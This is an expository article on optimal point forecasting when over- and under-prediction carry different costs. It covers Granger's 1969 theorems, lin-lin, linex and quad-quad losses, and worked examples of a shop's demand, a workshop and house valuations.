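# Optimal point prediction when over-prediction and under-prediction carry different costs

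## What makes a single-number forecast optimal?

A point forecast is a single number that predicts an uncertain quantity, such as next week's demand for a product or the highest level a river will reach in spring. Nearly all point forecasts are somewhat wrong, and an error in one direction is often worse than an error of the same size in the other. The econometrician Clive Granger (1999) gives everyday examples in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*. A traveller who reaches the airport ten minutes late may miss the flight, while arriving ten minutes early wastes only ten minutes. Similarly, a lecture room with 20 seats too few leaves 20 students standing, which is worse than the small waste of having 20 spare seats.

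The same imbalance appears where more is at stake. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026), a work on choosing statistical models to suit one quantity of interest, notes that in flood prediction, underestimating high water may do more harm than overestimating it. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (2025) deals with the demand forecasts Amazon uses for the last leg of delivery. It starts with a forecast that is as likely to fall below demand as above it, then shifts that forecast by a calculated amount because the two errors cost the company different sums.

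When over-prediction and under-prediction have different costs, a forecaster who wants to keep the average cost low will usually shift the forecast towards the less costly error. For example, a traveller leaves early, and a lecturer books a bigger room than the average attendance would fill. The theory of optimal point prediction gives the size of this shift, based on the costs and how uncertain the outcome is.

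### Outcomes, errors and costs

Write y for the outcome and f for the forecast. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

e = y - f

A positive error means the forecast was too low (under-prediction), and a negative error means it was too high (over-prediction). If a lecturer books 60 seats and 80 students come, the error is +20. Someone who deliberately forecasts high will therefore have negative errors on average. Some of the literature uses the opposite sign convention. For example, Tilmann Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, subtracts the outcome from the forecast.

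The forecaster has some information before the outcome y is known, such as past sales, the season and the price. The conditional distribution of y gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes given that information. Its mean, mu, is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes. Its variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, sigma, which measures spread in the same units as y. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. The median is the 0.5 quantile.

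From here on, the example is a shop that must forecast demand for a product. Demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The curve is symmetric, so the median is also 100. Demand has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 90 and 110, and its 0.9 quantile is about 112.8.

The distribution describes what may happen. A loss function, which Granger calls a cost function, adds how much each mistake would hurt, by assigning a cost to every combination of outcome and forecast. In the simplest case the cost depends on the error alone, so that one can write it as C(e). Granger chooses this case for convenience, while noting that costs could also vary with, say, the state of the economy. He then asks for very little:

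- C(0) = 0, so a perfect forecast costs nothing.
- C(e) is never negative.
- C(e) never falls as e moves away from zero, on either side.

These conditions leave the two sides free to differ. They also allow costs that rise steeply at first and then level off, or that stay at zero for small errors. In the example, each missing unit costs the shop 3, mostly in lost sales, and each surplus unit costs 1, mostly in storage. The loss function is therefore

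C(e) = 3e when e is positive, and C(e) = -e when e is zero or negative.

A forecast ten units too low costs the shop 30, and one ten units too high costs 10. The shop cannot know which error it will make, so it has to average the possible costs, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected loss, E[C(y - f)], where E is the mean over the conditional distribution of y.

### The condition that an optimal forecast satisfies

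The optimal forecast is the value of f that makes the expected loss as small as possible. Decision theorists call it the Bayes rule. To find it, write the expected loss as an integral over the possible outcomes, with p(y) for the probability density:

E[C(y - f)] = ∫ C(y - f) p(y) dy

Now change f slightly. Since f enters the error with a minus sign, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to f is -E[C'(y - f)], where C' is the slope of the loss function. At a smooth minimum this derivative is zero, which gives the first-order condition:

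E[C'(y - f)] = 0

Raising the forecast a little makes every under-prediction smaller and every over-prediction larger. The slope C' is the rate at which cost changes with the error; it is positive or zero for under-predictions and negative or zero for over-predictions. The forecast should go up if the expected saving on under-predictions exceeds the expected extra cost on over-predictions, and down if the saving is smaller. The condition is met when the two are equal, so that no small change to the forecast lowers the expected cost.

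The shop's loss function has a corner at e = 0, so it has no single slope there. Granger treats such a corner as a technicality, because a smooth function can approximate the original as closely as one likes, and with a continuous distribution an error of exactly zero has probability zero anyway. When C is convex, meaning that each extra unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before, any solution of the condition is a minimum. Granger's three requirements do not guarantee convexity, and without it a solution may be only a local minimum, or even a maximum, so one has to compare the candidates. An optimal forecast need not exist or be unique, though Gneiting observes that in most cases of practical interest it exists and that it is frequently unique.

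### Squared error and the mean

Under squared error, C(e) = e², the slope is 2e, so the first-order condition becomes 2E[y - f] = 0. The optimal forecast is therefore f = mu, the conditional mean.

Nothing in that step used the shape of the distribution. A second derivation makes this plainer and also gives the price of departing from the mean. Split the error into two parts, y - f = (y - mu) + (mu - f), then square it and take expectations. The cross term disappears because y - mu averages to zero, which leaves

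E[(y - f)²] = sigma² + (mu - f)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero when f equals mu and positive otherwise. In the shop's case, the expected squared error is 100 for a forecast of 100 and 109 for a forecast of 103. The formula also holds for distributions that are skewed or have several peaks, if the variance is finite.

The optimal forecast for the same distribution can differ between loss functions. Suppose that a workshop will receive an order for ten machines with probability 0.1 and no order otherwise. The mean is 1 and the median is 0. Under squared error, a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 9, against 10 for a forecast of 0, so the mean is the better forecast, even though an order for one machine will never arrive. Under absolute error, which is the size of the miss, the forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 1.8, against 1 for the forecast of 0. The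 median is always optimal under absolute error. The slope of the loss is +1 for every under-prediction and -1 for every over-prediction, so the first-order condition holds when the two are equally probable.

A request for a "best" forecast is therefore incomplete. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), whom Gneiting quotes, complained that people who ask for a prediction seldom define "best", and that the replies may be means, medians, modes or other quantiles. To illustrate the problem, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a highly volatile asset and scored three forecasters on them. A "statistician" knew how the data arose and forecast the true conditional mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

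The statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, whose forecast ignored the data, had the lowest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The asset's distribution was strongly skewed, with a conditional median only 0.455 times its conditional mean. The statistician knew the distribution but forecast its mean, which is optimal for squared error but not for absolute error. Forecasting the median would have reduced the average absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss function in advance or asking them for a named feature of the distribution, such as the mean or a quantile, and scoring their answers with a loss function suited to that feature.

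### Why squared error became the default

Squared error entered statistics through astronomy and geodesy. In 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets, Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which fits an equation to observations by minimising the sum of the squared discrepancies. According to the historical survey *The Method of Least Squares*, the method was easy to apply apart from the labour of computing, but it lacked a theoretical foundation. Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied two. In 1809 he assumed that the arithmetic mean of repeated observations is the most probable value of the quantity observed, showed that only the normal distribution of errors fits this assumption, and derived least squares from it. In 1823 he instead assumed that the importance of an error grows as its square, and critics accused him of begging the question.

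According to the historian Oscar Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, Gauss called the quadratic function the simplest choice and mentioned other advantages without spelling them out. He did not present it as a measured loss. Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked with the expected absolute error instead, which Sheynin notes made the calculations practicable only for the normal distribution. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least squares, method of* still lists a loss proportional to the squared error as an assumption of Gauss's version. This assumption is fairly harmless for an astronomer measuring an angle, who seldom has a reason to fear an error in one direction more than the other, but a shopkeeper can't rely on that symmetry.

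Squared error is convenient because its derivative is linear, so the first-order condition is easy to solve, and the forecaster needs to model only the mean, not the rest of the distribution. Granger wrote in 1999 that the overwhelming majority of forecasting work used squared error "largely for mathematical convenience". He had already objected to this in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted in 2001), which starts from the observation that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and will often be non-symmetric.

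Academic practice changed little in the decades that followed. Gneiting reviewed the articles that scored forecasts in the 2008 volumes of leading journals. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of 63 used squared error, as did all five in the *Journal of Econometrics*. Teaching may have helped this practice last. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for judging forecasts by the decisions they serve, and notes that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention the idea. *Focused Information Criteria* reports that the vast majority of the literature in its area of statistics still aims to minimize mean squared error.

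Businesses have moved away from squared error, but hardly towards measures based on their own costs. In the surveys that Gneiting collected, 27 per cent of respondents used squared error in 1982 and 9 per cent did in 2007. For absolute percentage error, which is the size of the miss as a fraction of the outcome, the shares were 9 per cent and 44 per cent. Gneiting supposes that percentage errors appeal to businesses because demand, sales and costs are never negative. But absolute percentage error is also asymmetric, in a way its users may not have intended. In his simulation, the pessimist scored best on this measure, and smaller forecasts had better expected scores.

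### What the mean costs the shop

A full predictive distribution would let all users find the best number for their own costs, whereas a forecast of the mean alone is guaranteed to suit only those whose loss is squared error or equivalent to it. People still ask for single numbers because of reporting rules or tradition, or because someone has to act on them. Deciding how to act is a further step after forecasting, and in the example the shop orders as many units as it forecasts.

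Suppose that the shop follows the usual practice and forecasts the mean, 100. For a normal distribution, the expected amount by which demand exceeds its mean, counting zero whenever it falls short, is sigma divided by the square root of 2π. Here that is 10 × 0.399, or about 3.99 units. By symmetry the expected surplus is also 3.99 units. The expected cost is then

3 × 3.99 + 1 × 3.99 ≈ 16.0

Shortages account for about 12 of the 16. The first-order condition requires the expected slope of the loss to be zero. At a forecast of 100, demand is equally likely to lie above or below the forecast, so the slope is +3 or -1 with equal probability and its expected value is +1. The positive sign means that the forecast is too low, so the shop should order more than 100 units. Granger's 1969 paper gives the size of the increase for loss functions of exactly this kind.

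## What did Granger prove in 1969?

Granger's 1969 paper appeared in the *Operational Research Quarterly*, a journal for people who plan things like stocks and production. It deals with forecasters who can usually work out how much an error of a given size cost them. They could use classical prediction theory only if that cost was proportional to the square of the error.

Granger suggested keeping the classical forecast and adding a constant to it. A shop that loses more from shortages than from surpluses would forecast demand by least squares, then add the same few units to every forecast. He called this "useful, although suboptimal". The paper also contains two theorems giving conditions under which the constant is zero, and a formula for the constant when cost rises linearly with the error on each side of zero.

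Let the forecast be f = mu + s, where mu is the conditional mean and s is the shift. Much of the literature calls the best shift the optimal bias. A forecaster who shifts upwards by s makes errors that average -s.

### Why one constant can serve every forecast

Suppose that the shop's mean demand for the coming week is 40 units plus 0.6 times last week's demand, and that actual demand varies normally around this mean with a standard deviation of 10. After a week with demand of 100, the mean is 100, as in the example so far. After a week of 120 it is 112, and after a week of 80 it is 88. With the shop's costs, the best shift is 6.7 units above the mean every week (the derivation comes below), so the three forecasts should be 106.7, 118.7 and 94.7.

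To see why, write demand as y = mu + x, where x is the part that the forecaster cannot foresee. The forecast error is then y - f = x - s, and the expected loss is

E[C(x - s)]

This expression no longer contains the mean, so the value of s that minimizes it depends only on the loss function and the distribution of x. If x has the same distribution every week, the same s is optimal every week. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) use this substitution in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* to prove more general results.

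A Gaussian process is a sequence of random quantities in which any group has a joint normal distribution. The mean of the next value, given the past, is therefore a linear function of the past values, and the variance around that mean does not depend on what those values were. When the variance is also the same at every date, x is always normal with mean zero and a fixed spread, so a constant shift is exactly optimal. A constant shift is also optimal for any other fixed distribution of x. If demand had a long upper tail every week, for example, the shop would still need a single constant shift, but of a different size.

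However, each forecast horizon needs its own constant, because errors usually grow as the forecast looks further ahead. When the shop forecasts two weeks ahead, next week's surprise carries over with a weight of 0.6, so the error variance is 100 + 0.36 × 100 = 136 and the standard deviation is about 11.7. The best constant is 7.9 units.

The constant becomes suboptimal when the distribution of x changes with what the forecaster knows, for example when demand is more erratic in some weeks than in others. Christoffersen and Diebold regard this as one of two limits on Granger's result. The other is that the loss must depend on the error alone. A well-chosen constant can still help. A firm can try different values of s on its past least-squares errors and keep the one with the lowest average cost. Since s = 0 is one of the values tried, the adjusted forecasts cannot have cost more over that period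 than the unadjusted ones, though the adjustment will have been too large in some weeks and too small in others.

Engineers had already worked on the same problem for filters and control systems. Their textbooks often described alternatives to squared error as physically meaningful, but set them aside as mathematically unmanageable. Sherman (1958), in *Non-mean-square error criteria*, showed that for Gaussian processes, all the alternatives in three recent textbooks led to Norbert Wiener's linear predictor, which minimises the mean squared error. Brown (1962), in *Asymmetric non-mean-square error criteria*, extended the result to criteria that treat positive and negative errors differently.

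Brown's extension is compatible with the shop's case, where the least-squares forecast of 100 is too low, because the engineer in Brown's setting cannot choose a constant to add to the forecast. A linear filter applied to signals with mean zero always leaves an error with mean zero, so such filters differ only in how widely their errors spread. Brown proved that, among these filters, the expected cost never falls as the mean squared error rises.

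The argument still holds when the forecaster adds a constant to the forecast. Suppose the errors have standard deviation v and the forecaster shifts the forecast by k times v. The error is then v(z - k), where z is a standard normal variable (one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For any given z and k, a larger v makes the error larger without changing its sign, so the cost cannot fall. The forecaster therefore does best to make v as small as possible, which least squares does, and then to choose k to suit the costs. This is a good justification for Granger's proposal in the Gaussian case, where unequal costs affect only the constant and not how the forecaster should use past data.

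### When the best constant is zero

Both of Granger's theorems assume that the loss is symmetric, C(-e) = C(e), and that the density of the outcome is symmetric about mu. One theorem adds a further condition on the loss, and the other adds one on the density.

The convex-loss theorem requires a strictly convex loss, meaning that each extra unit of error adds more to the loss than the unit before it. Squared error and the fourth power of the error are both strictly convex. If the expected loss is also finite, the mean is the only optimal forecast.

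A short proof compares a shift of s with a shift of -s. Since x and -x have the same distribution and the loss ignores the sign of the error, the two shifts cost the same:

E[C(x - s)] = E[C(x + s)]

Either one therefore costs as much as their average:

E[C(x - s)] = E[½C(x - s) + ½C(x + s)]

For any x and any nonzero shift s, x is the midpoint of x - s and x + s. Because C is strictly convex, the average loss at those two points is greater than C(x). Taking the expectation over x shows that any nonzero shift gives a larger expected loss than E[C(x)], the expected loss from forecasting the mean. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, for instance, the shop's expected loss is 30,000 at a forecast of 100 and 35,481 at either 97 or 103.

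Absolute error is convex but not strictly convex, because each extra unit of error adds the same loss. The mean of a symmetric distribution is still optimal under it, but other forecasts may be equally good. If the outcome is +1 or -1 with equal probability, every forecast from -1 to +1 has an expected absolute error of 1.

DeGroot and Rao (1963), in *Bayes Estimation with Convex Loss*, had already given a general solution for choosing the best estimate under convex loss. They examined in some detail losses equal to the error's size raised to a power k of at least 1. The best estimate is the median when k = 1 and the mean when k = 2. These differ for a skewed distribution but are equal for a symmetric one, in which case the convex-loss theorem implies that the mean is also the best estimate for every other k above 1.

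The single-peak theorem puts its extra condition on the density, which must be unimodal, meaning that it has one peak, at mu, and never rises as one moves away from it. The loss can then be almost any symmetric function that never falls as the size of the error grows. It need not be strictly convex, so it may level off, for instance because a contract caps the penalty, or stay at zero for small errors.

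Here the proof uses the probability that the cost is at most c, for any level c. Errors that cost no more than c lie between -r and r, so the cost is at most c whenever the outcome falls in an interval of length 2r centred on the forecast. As the forecast moves right from mu, the interval gains outcomes at its right edge and loses others at its left edge. The right edge is farther from mu than the left edge, so the density there is no higher, and the interval loses at least as much probability as it gains. The same is true when the forecast moves left, so the interval holds the most probability when it is centred on mu.

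The shop's demand falls within ten units of a forecast of 100 with probability 0.68, and within ten units of a forecast of 105 with probability 0.62.

The same is true at every cost level, and the expected cost is the sum, over all levels, of the probability of exceeding them:

E[C] = ∫ P(C > c) dc, with c running from 0 to infinity

Each of these probabilities is as small as possible when f = mu, so the integral is too. The proof also shows that, under the theorem's conditions, the mean minimises the median cost and the chance that the cost exceeds any fixed limit. A manager who cares only about avoiding very costly errors would therefore choose the same prediction as one who cares about the average cost.

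The mean is not always the only optimal forecast here. Suppose every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely, and an error costs 1 if it is larger than one unit and nothing otherwise. Any forecast from 1 to 9 then has the lowest possible expected cost, 0.8.

The normal density is symmetric and has a single peak, so the theorem covers Sherman's case of symmetric criteria and a Gaussian process. The same condition appears in estimation theory, where the best estimate of an unknown parameter is the same for every symmetric loss function if the parameter's distribution, given the data, is symmetric and unimodal. Rukhin (1978) started from this known result in *Universal Bayes Estimators* and described the statistical models in which such distributions arise.

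### Why symmetry alone is not enough

The 1969 paper includes an example in which both the loss and the density are symmetric but the mean is not optimal. So the extra conditions cannot all be dropped, even though in such a case errors of +5 and -5 carry the same loss and are equally likely.

A simple case of this kind has an outcome of +1 or -1, each with probability one half, and a cost equal to the square root of the size of the error. The mean is 0. A forecast of 0 always misses by one unit, so it always costs 1. A forecast of 1 is exactly right half the time and misses by two units the other half, so its expected cost is

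½ × 0 + ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71

A forecast of -1 has the same expected cost. A forecast of 0 has the highest expected cost of any forecast between -1 and +1. It satisfies the first-order condition, because the slopes of the loss at the two possible errors cancel, but it is a local maximum of the expected cost.

The example still works if each of the two possible outcomes is replaced by a narrow normal hump with standard deviation 0.1, which gives a smooth, symmetric density with two peaks. The expected loss is then about 1.00 for a forecast of 0 and about 0.84 for a forecast of 1.

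Costs with this shape arise when an error triggers a largely fixed expense. Suppose a shop will sell about 120 units if a rival closes and about 80 if the rival stays open, with equal probability. The shop must pay for an emergency delivery if it orders too few units, or for a van to return the surplus if it orders too many, and neither bill depends much on the number of units. If it ordered the mean, 100, it would pay one of these bills every time. Ordering 80 or 120 would avoid a bill about half the time.

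The square-root example also reveals a mistake in Granger's 1999 outline of forecast theory. In recalling the two theorems from 1969, he requires the loss to be strictly increasing as the error moves away from zero, whereas his general definition of a loss requires only that it never fall. The square root of the error's size meets this stricter condition, yet the mean still has a higher expected loss than +1 or -1.

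The derivative C' must be strictly increasing over the whole range from negative to positive errors. This is the same as strict convexity, and the proof above fails without some form of it. Suppose the cost is the size of the error raised to the power k. In the two-outcome example, forecasting the mean, 0, has an expected cost of 1, and forecasting 1 has an expected cost of 2^(k-1). The mean is the better forecast when k is above 1, equally good when k equals 1, and worse when k is below 1, even though the cost strictly increases with the size of the error in all three cases.

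The difference matters in practice because Granger bases advice on the weaker condition. Later in the paper, he writes that a model that yields only the conditional mean will yield the optimal forecast when the loss is symmetric and monotonic and the distribution is symmetric. This advice is safe for distributions with a single peak, such as the normal. But a forecaster who faces two distinct scenarios, and whose loss levels off as errors grow, needs to know more than the mean.

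### The formula for straight-line costs

Of the two kinds of symmetry, the one in the distribution is often easier to defend. In their 1986 textbook Granger and Paul Newbold, whom Christoffersen and Diebold quote, thought that forecasters would readily accept it, but that "an assumption of symmetry for the cost function is much less acceptable". For unequal costs the 1969 paper solves the simplest case, which is also the shop's. Each unit of under-prediction costs a and each unit of over-prediction costs b, where both are positive:

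C(e) = ae when e is positive, and C(e) = -be when e is zero or negative.

Such a loss is called lin-lin, because it is linear on both sides of zero. Other names are pinball loss and check loss. Its expected value has one part for outcomes above the forecast and one for outcomes below it:

E[C] = a ∫ (y - f) p(y) dy (for y above f) + b ∫ (f - y) p(y) dy (for y below f)

Let F(f) be the probability that the outcome is at or below f. Raising the forecast slightly also moves the boundary between the two integrals, but this has no effect on the total, because the error at the boundary is zero. The derivative with respect to f is therefore

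-a[1 - F(f)] + bF(f)

Setting it to zero gives

F(f) = a/(a + b)

The optimal forecast is the quantile at which the probability of a lower outcome equals the unit cost of under-prediction divided by the sum of the two unit costs. The second derivative of expected cost, (a + b)p(f), is never negative, so this forecast minimizes expected cost. The same formula solves a stocking problem in inventory management, and quantile regression uses the same loss function.

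For the shop, a = 3 and b = 1, so the best forecast is the 0.75 quantile of demand. In a standard normal distribution the 0.75 quantile is 0.674, so the shift is 0.674 × 10, or about 6.7 units, and the shop should order 106.7. (If it can only order whole units, 107 is best.)

Christoffersen and Diebold also derive the expected cost of any forecast when the distribution is normal. With k for the shift divided by sigma, phi for the standard normal density and Phi for its cumulative probability, the cost is

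(a + b) × sigma × phi(k) + s × [(a + b)Phi(k) - a]

At the optimum the square bracket is zero, so the expected cost is 4 × 10 × 0.318 ≈ 12.7, compared with 16.0 at the mean. The table shows how the balance changes as the shop raises its forecast. The third and fourth columns give the expected effects, per unit, of a further small increase.

| Forecast | Probability that demand is higher | Saving on shortages | Extra cost of surpluses | Expected cost |
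|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| 105 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 12.9 |
| 106.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 12.7 |
| 110 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 13.3 |
| 115 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 16.2 |

Moving the forecast from the mean to the optimum cuts the expected cost by a fifth. The expected shortage falls from 3.99 units to 1.49, while the expected surplus rises from 3.99 to 8.24. The cost changes little near the optimum, so rounding the forecast to 105 or 110 adds less than 1 to it. A forecast of 115, however, costs slightly more than the mean. If someone at the shop mixes up the two unit costs, or the sign of the error, the forecast will shift the wrong way, to 93.3, and the expected cost will be 26.2.

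Only the ratio of the two costs matters for the forecast. Dividing both by a + b turns the shop's 3 and 1 into 0.75 and 0.25 without changing the best forecast. Many authors therefore use a single number, alpha, for the cost of under-prediction and set the cost of over-prediction to 1 - alpha. Lee (2007) uses this form in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*. The optimal forecast is then the alpha-quantile.

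The 1999 outline has a slip here as well. Granger writes the cost of under-prediction as a + b per unit and the cost of over-prediction as a, and he correctly gives the condition for the best forecast as F(f) = (a + b)/(2a + b). He then adds that the forecast is the median when a = b, but the median requires b = 0. When a = b, under-prediction costs twice as much as over-prediction, and the formula gives the two-thirds quantile, which would be 104.3 for the shop's demand. Earlier in the paper, he gives b = 0 as the condition for this family of losses to be symmetric. The remark would be right if a and b were the two unit costs, as they are in the formula above.

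The derivation works for any continuous distribution. The forecast can be read off a graph of the cumulative distribution, as the value at which the curve reaches a/(a + b). If the distribution has jumps, the forecast is the lowest value at which the cumulative probability is at least a/(a + b). The workshop, for example, has a 0.1 chance of an order for ten machines and otherwise receives no order. Preparing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 10a = a, and preparing ten machines has an expected cost of 0.9 × 10b = 9b. The workshop should prepare nothing if a missing machine costs less than nine times as much as a surplus one, and all ten if it costs more. Preparing one machine, the mean order, never has a lower expected cost than both of these options, and it ties with them only when the ratio is exactly nine.

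To use the formula, a forecaster needs values for a and b. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, estimated them for an estate agent who valued houses for their owners. A valuation that is too low may lose the owner money, while one that is too high may leave the house unsold for a long time, and either may lead to a claim against the agent. They asked the agent for the typical expected loss in a series of hypothetical cases, then fitted straight lines to the answers. The estimated loss was 0.993 per dollar of underestimation and 1.465 per dollar of overestimation.

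Over-prediction therefore costs the agent more than under-prediction, the reverse of the shop's situation. The best valuation is the quantile at 0.993/(0.993 + 1.465), or about 0.40, which for a normal distribution is 0.24 standard deviations below the mean. Cain and Janssen also fitted a price model to 133 houses that had sold for an average of about 110,000 dollars, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 8,500 dollars. With errors of that size, the agent should quote roughly 2,100 dollars less than the expected price.

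## How does the best shift depend on the shape of the loss and of the distribution?

Under lin-lin loss, the thirtieth missing unit costs the shop the same as the first, which is often unrealistic. Running a few units short disappoints a few customers, but a shop that runs 30 short may lose regular customers for good. When costs rise faster than the error, the best shift is no longer a simple quantile, and it depends more on the outcome's distribution far from its mean.

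### Linex loss

The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for such cases in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975), where the problem was to value property for taxation. An assessor who values a house too low gives up some tax, roughly in proportion to the error, whereas a valuation that is far too high can lead to a dispute. Varian's loss function is called linex because it is close to linear on one side of zero and close to exponential on the other:

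C(e) = exp(lambda e) - lambda e - 1

With a positive lambda, the cost of under-prediction grows roughly exponentially with the size of the error. A negative lambda reverses the two sides, which is what the tax assessor needs. If the shop had linex loss with lambda = 0.1, shortages of 10, 20 and 30 units would cost 0.72, 4.39 and 16.09, and surpluses of the same sizes would cost 0.37, 1.14 and 2.05. The ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost therefore rises from about 2 to about 8. When lambda e is small, the loss is close to lambda² e²/2, so squared error is a limiting case of linex.

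To find the best shift, recall that the error is x - s, where x is the unforeseeable part of the outcome and s is the shift. Since x averages to zero, the expected loss is

E[C] = exp(-lambda s) M(lambda) + lambda s - 1, where M(lambda) = E[exp(lambda x)]

M is the moment generating function of the outcome about its mean. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives exp(lambda s) = M(lambda), and therefore

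s = log M(lambda) / lambda

where log is the natural logarithm. The expected loss is convex in s, so this is the minimum. For a normal outcome M(lambda) = exp(lambda² sigma²/2), and the shift becomes

s = lambda sigma²/2

The shop's shift is 0.1 × 100/2 = 5 units, so its forecast is 105.0. Christoffersen and Diebold also give the expected loss, which is lambda² sigma²/2 at the optimum and exp(lambda² sigma²/2) - 1 at the mean. For the shop, these are 0.50 and 0.65, so forecasting the mean raises the expected loss by about 30 per cent.

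For a normal outcome, the linex shift is proportional to the variance, while the lin-lin shift is proportional to the standard deviation. The value of lambda also depends on the unit of demand, so if the shop counted in dozens, it would need lambda = 1.2 to describe the same costs.

### Skewed outcomes

For other distributions, a series expansion of log M(lambda) shows which features of the outcome matter. Write kappa3 for E[x³], which is positive when the outcome has a long upper tail. Then

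s = lambda sigma²/2 + lambda² kappa3/6 + further terms

A long upper tail increases the shift when under-prediction is penalized more heavily, because it makes very large shortages more likely. Suppose demand still has mean 100 and standard deviation 10 but equals 80 plus a gamma-distributed amount, which is never negative and has a long upper tail. Its skewness, kappa3 divided by sigma³, is 1. The second term then adds 1.7 units to the 5.0 from the variance, and the remaining terms bring the shift to its exact value of 7.7. If the long tail lies below the mean instead, the shift is 3.8.

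Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2005), in *Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?*, derive the same dependence on variance and skewness for forecasts of company earnings and note that skewness has little effect when lambda is small. The ratio of the second term to the first is lambda × sigma × skewness/3. In the shop's case this ratio is a third, but with lambda = 0.01 it would be about 3 per cent, and a forecaster could ignore the second term.

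### Uncertainty about the model

So far the shop has known its mean demand exactly. Real forecasters estimate it, and the econometrician Arnold Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, showed what this does to the linex shift. He took a standard regression with normal errors and a Bayesian forecaster who has no prior knowledge of the coefficients. Given the error variance sigma², the outcome is then normal around the least-squares forecast, with variance

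v = [1 + x'(X'X)⁻¹x] sigma²

Here X holds the explanatory variables for the past observations and x, in this formula only, holds those for the case to be forecast. The 1 stands for the part of the outcome that nobody could foresee. The other term comes from errors in the estimated coefficients, and it grows as the new case becomes less like the past ones. The optimal shift is lambda v/2. (Zellner measures the error as forecast minus outcome, so in his notation the correction has a minus sign.)

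In the simplest regression, the only coefficient is the mean, estimated from n past observations, and v is (1 + 1/n) sigma². If the shop had estimated its mean demand from four comparable weeks, v would be 125 and the shift would be 6.25 units instead of 5. Under squared error, the forecast would stay at the estimated mean despite this uncertainty.

Cain and Janssen valued two houses, one close to their sample average and one with more unusual features. With no prior knowledge of the coefficients, the predictive variance was 75 million squared dollars for the typical house and 96 million for the unusual one. Under the agent's fitted linex loss, the best valuation was 795 dollars below the mean for the typical house and 1,021 below for the unusual one, a 28 per cent larger reduction. Under lin-lin loss, the reduction rose by only 13 per cent, from 2,105 to 2,385 dollars, because it is proportional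 to the standard deviation rather than the variance.

Zellner also points out that the plain least-squares forecast is inadmissible under linex loss, meaning that another forecast, such as the shifted one, has a lower expected loss whatever the true coefficients are. The error of the least-squares forecast has the same normal distribution for every value of the coefficients, so the same shift always lowers the expected loss. He wanted to show that a biased forecast can be rational.

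### Quad-quad loss and expectiles

Linex treats over-prediction quite mildly, even when it is large. A forecaster who fears large errors in both directions, but fears one direction more, can use quad-quad loss: ae² for under-prediction and be² for over-prediction. The slope is then 2ae on one side and 2be on the other, and the first-order condition becomes

a × expected shortage = b × expected surplus

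Each of these averages counts errors on the other side as zero. As the forecast rises, the expected shortage falls and the expected surplus grows, so there is only one solution. Statisticians call it the expectile at level a/(a + b). *Circular Expectiles* (2026) credits expectiles to Newey and Powell (1987), who found them by minimising this loss.

*Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) explains an expectile as a quantile based on distance instead of frequency. If shortages have a cost of 3 and surpluses a cost of 1, the lin-lin forecast makes surpluses three times as frequent as shortages, while the quad-quad forecast makes the expected surplus three times as large as the expected shortage.

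To find the shift, note that the expected surplus minus the expected shortage is always s. With a = 3 and b = 1, the condition therefore says that the expected shortage is s/2. For a normal outcome with s = k sigma, this gives

phi(k) + k Phi(k) = 1.5k

The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. In Cain and Janssen's table, k is 0.436, so the shop's forecast is 104.4, with an expected shortage of 2.2 units and an expected surplus of 6.5. The lin-lin shift for the same weights is larger, at 0.674 standard deviations. It is also larger when the weights are more unequal. At 10 to 1, k is 0.90 and the lin-lin shift is 1.34 standard deviations, and at 100 to 1 they are 1.72 and 2.33.

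The quad-quad shift is smaller than the lin-lin shift because raising the forecast makes shortages smaller as well as rarer. Under quad-quad loss, the saving from one more unit depends on both the size and the frequency of shortages, so it shrinks faster than under lin-lin loss, where only frequency matters. The quad-quad cost of adding a unit to a surplus also rises with the size of the surplus.

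If under-prediction is penalized more heavily (a > b, or lambda > 0), the best quad-quad or linex forecast is above the mean for every distribution that is not concentrated on a single value, provided an optimum exists. Lin-lin loss does not guarantee this. For quad-quad, the expected shortage equals bs/(a - b) and must be positive, so s is positive. For linex, the result holds because the average of exp(lambda x) is greater than 1 whenever x varies around zero.

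Lin-lin loss can shift the forecast below the mean even when under-prediction costs more than over-prediction. Suppose a workshop has a 0.1 chance of an order for ten machines and otherwise gets no order, so its mean order is 1. If under-prediction costs 3 per machine and over-prediction costs 1, the workshop should prepare nothing. Quad-quad loss with the same weights gives a forecast of 2.5 machines, and linex loss with lambda = 0.1 gives 1.6.

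### A shift when costs are symmetric

Granger's theorems require a symmetric distribution as well as a symmetric loss. The symmetric double linex loss shows what happens without the first of these:

C(e) = exp(lambda e) + exp(-lambda e) - 2

It is the sum of two linex losses with opposite signs, so it is exponential on both sides and treats them equally. Its expected value is exp(-lambda s) M(lambda) + exp(lambda s) M(-lambda) - 2. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution that Granger reports in his 1999 outline:

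s = [log M(lambda) - log M(-lambda)] / (2 lambda)

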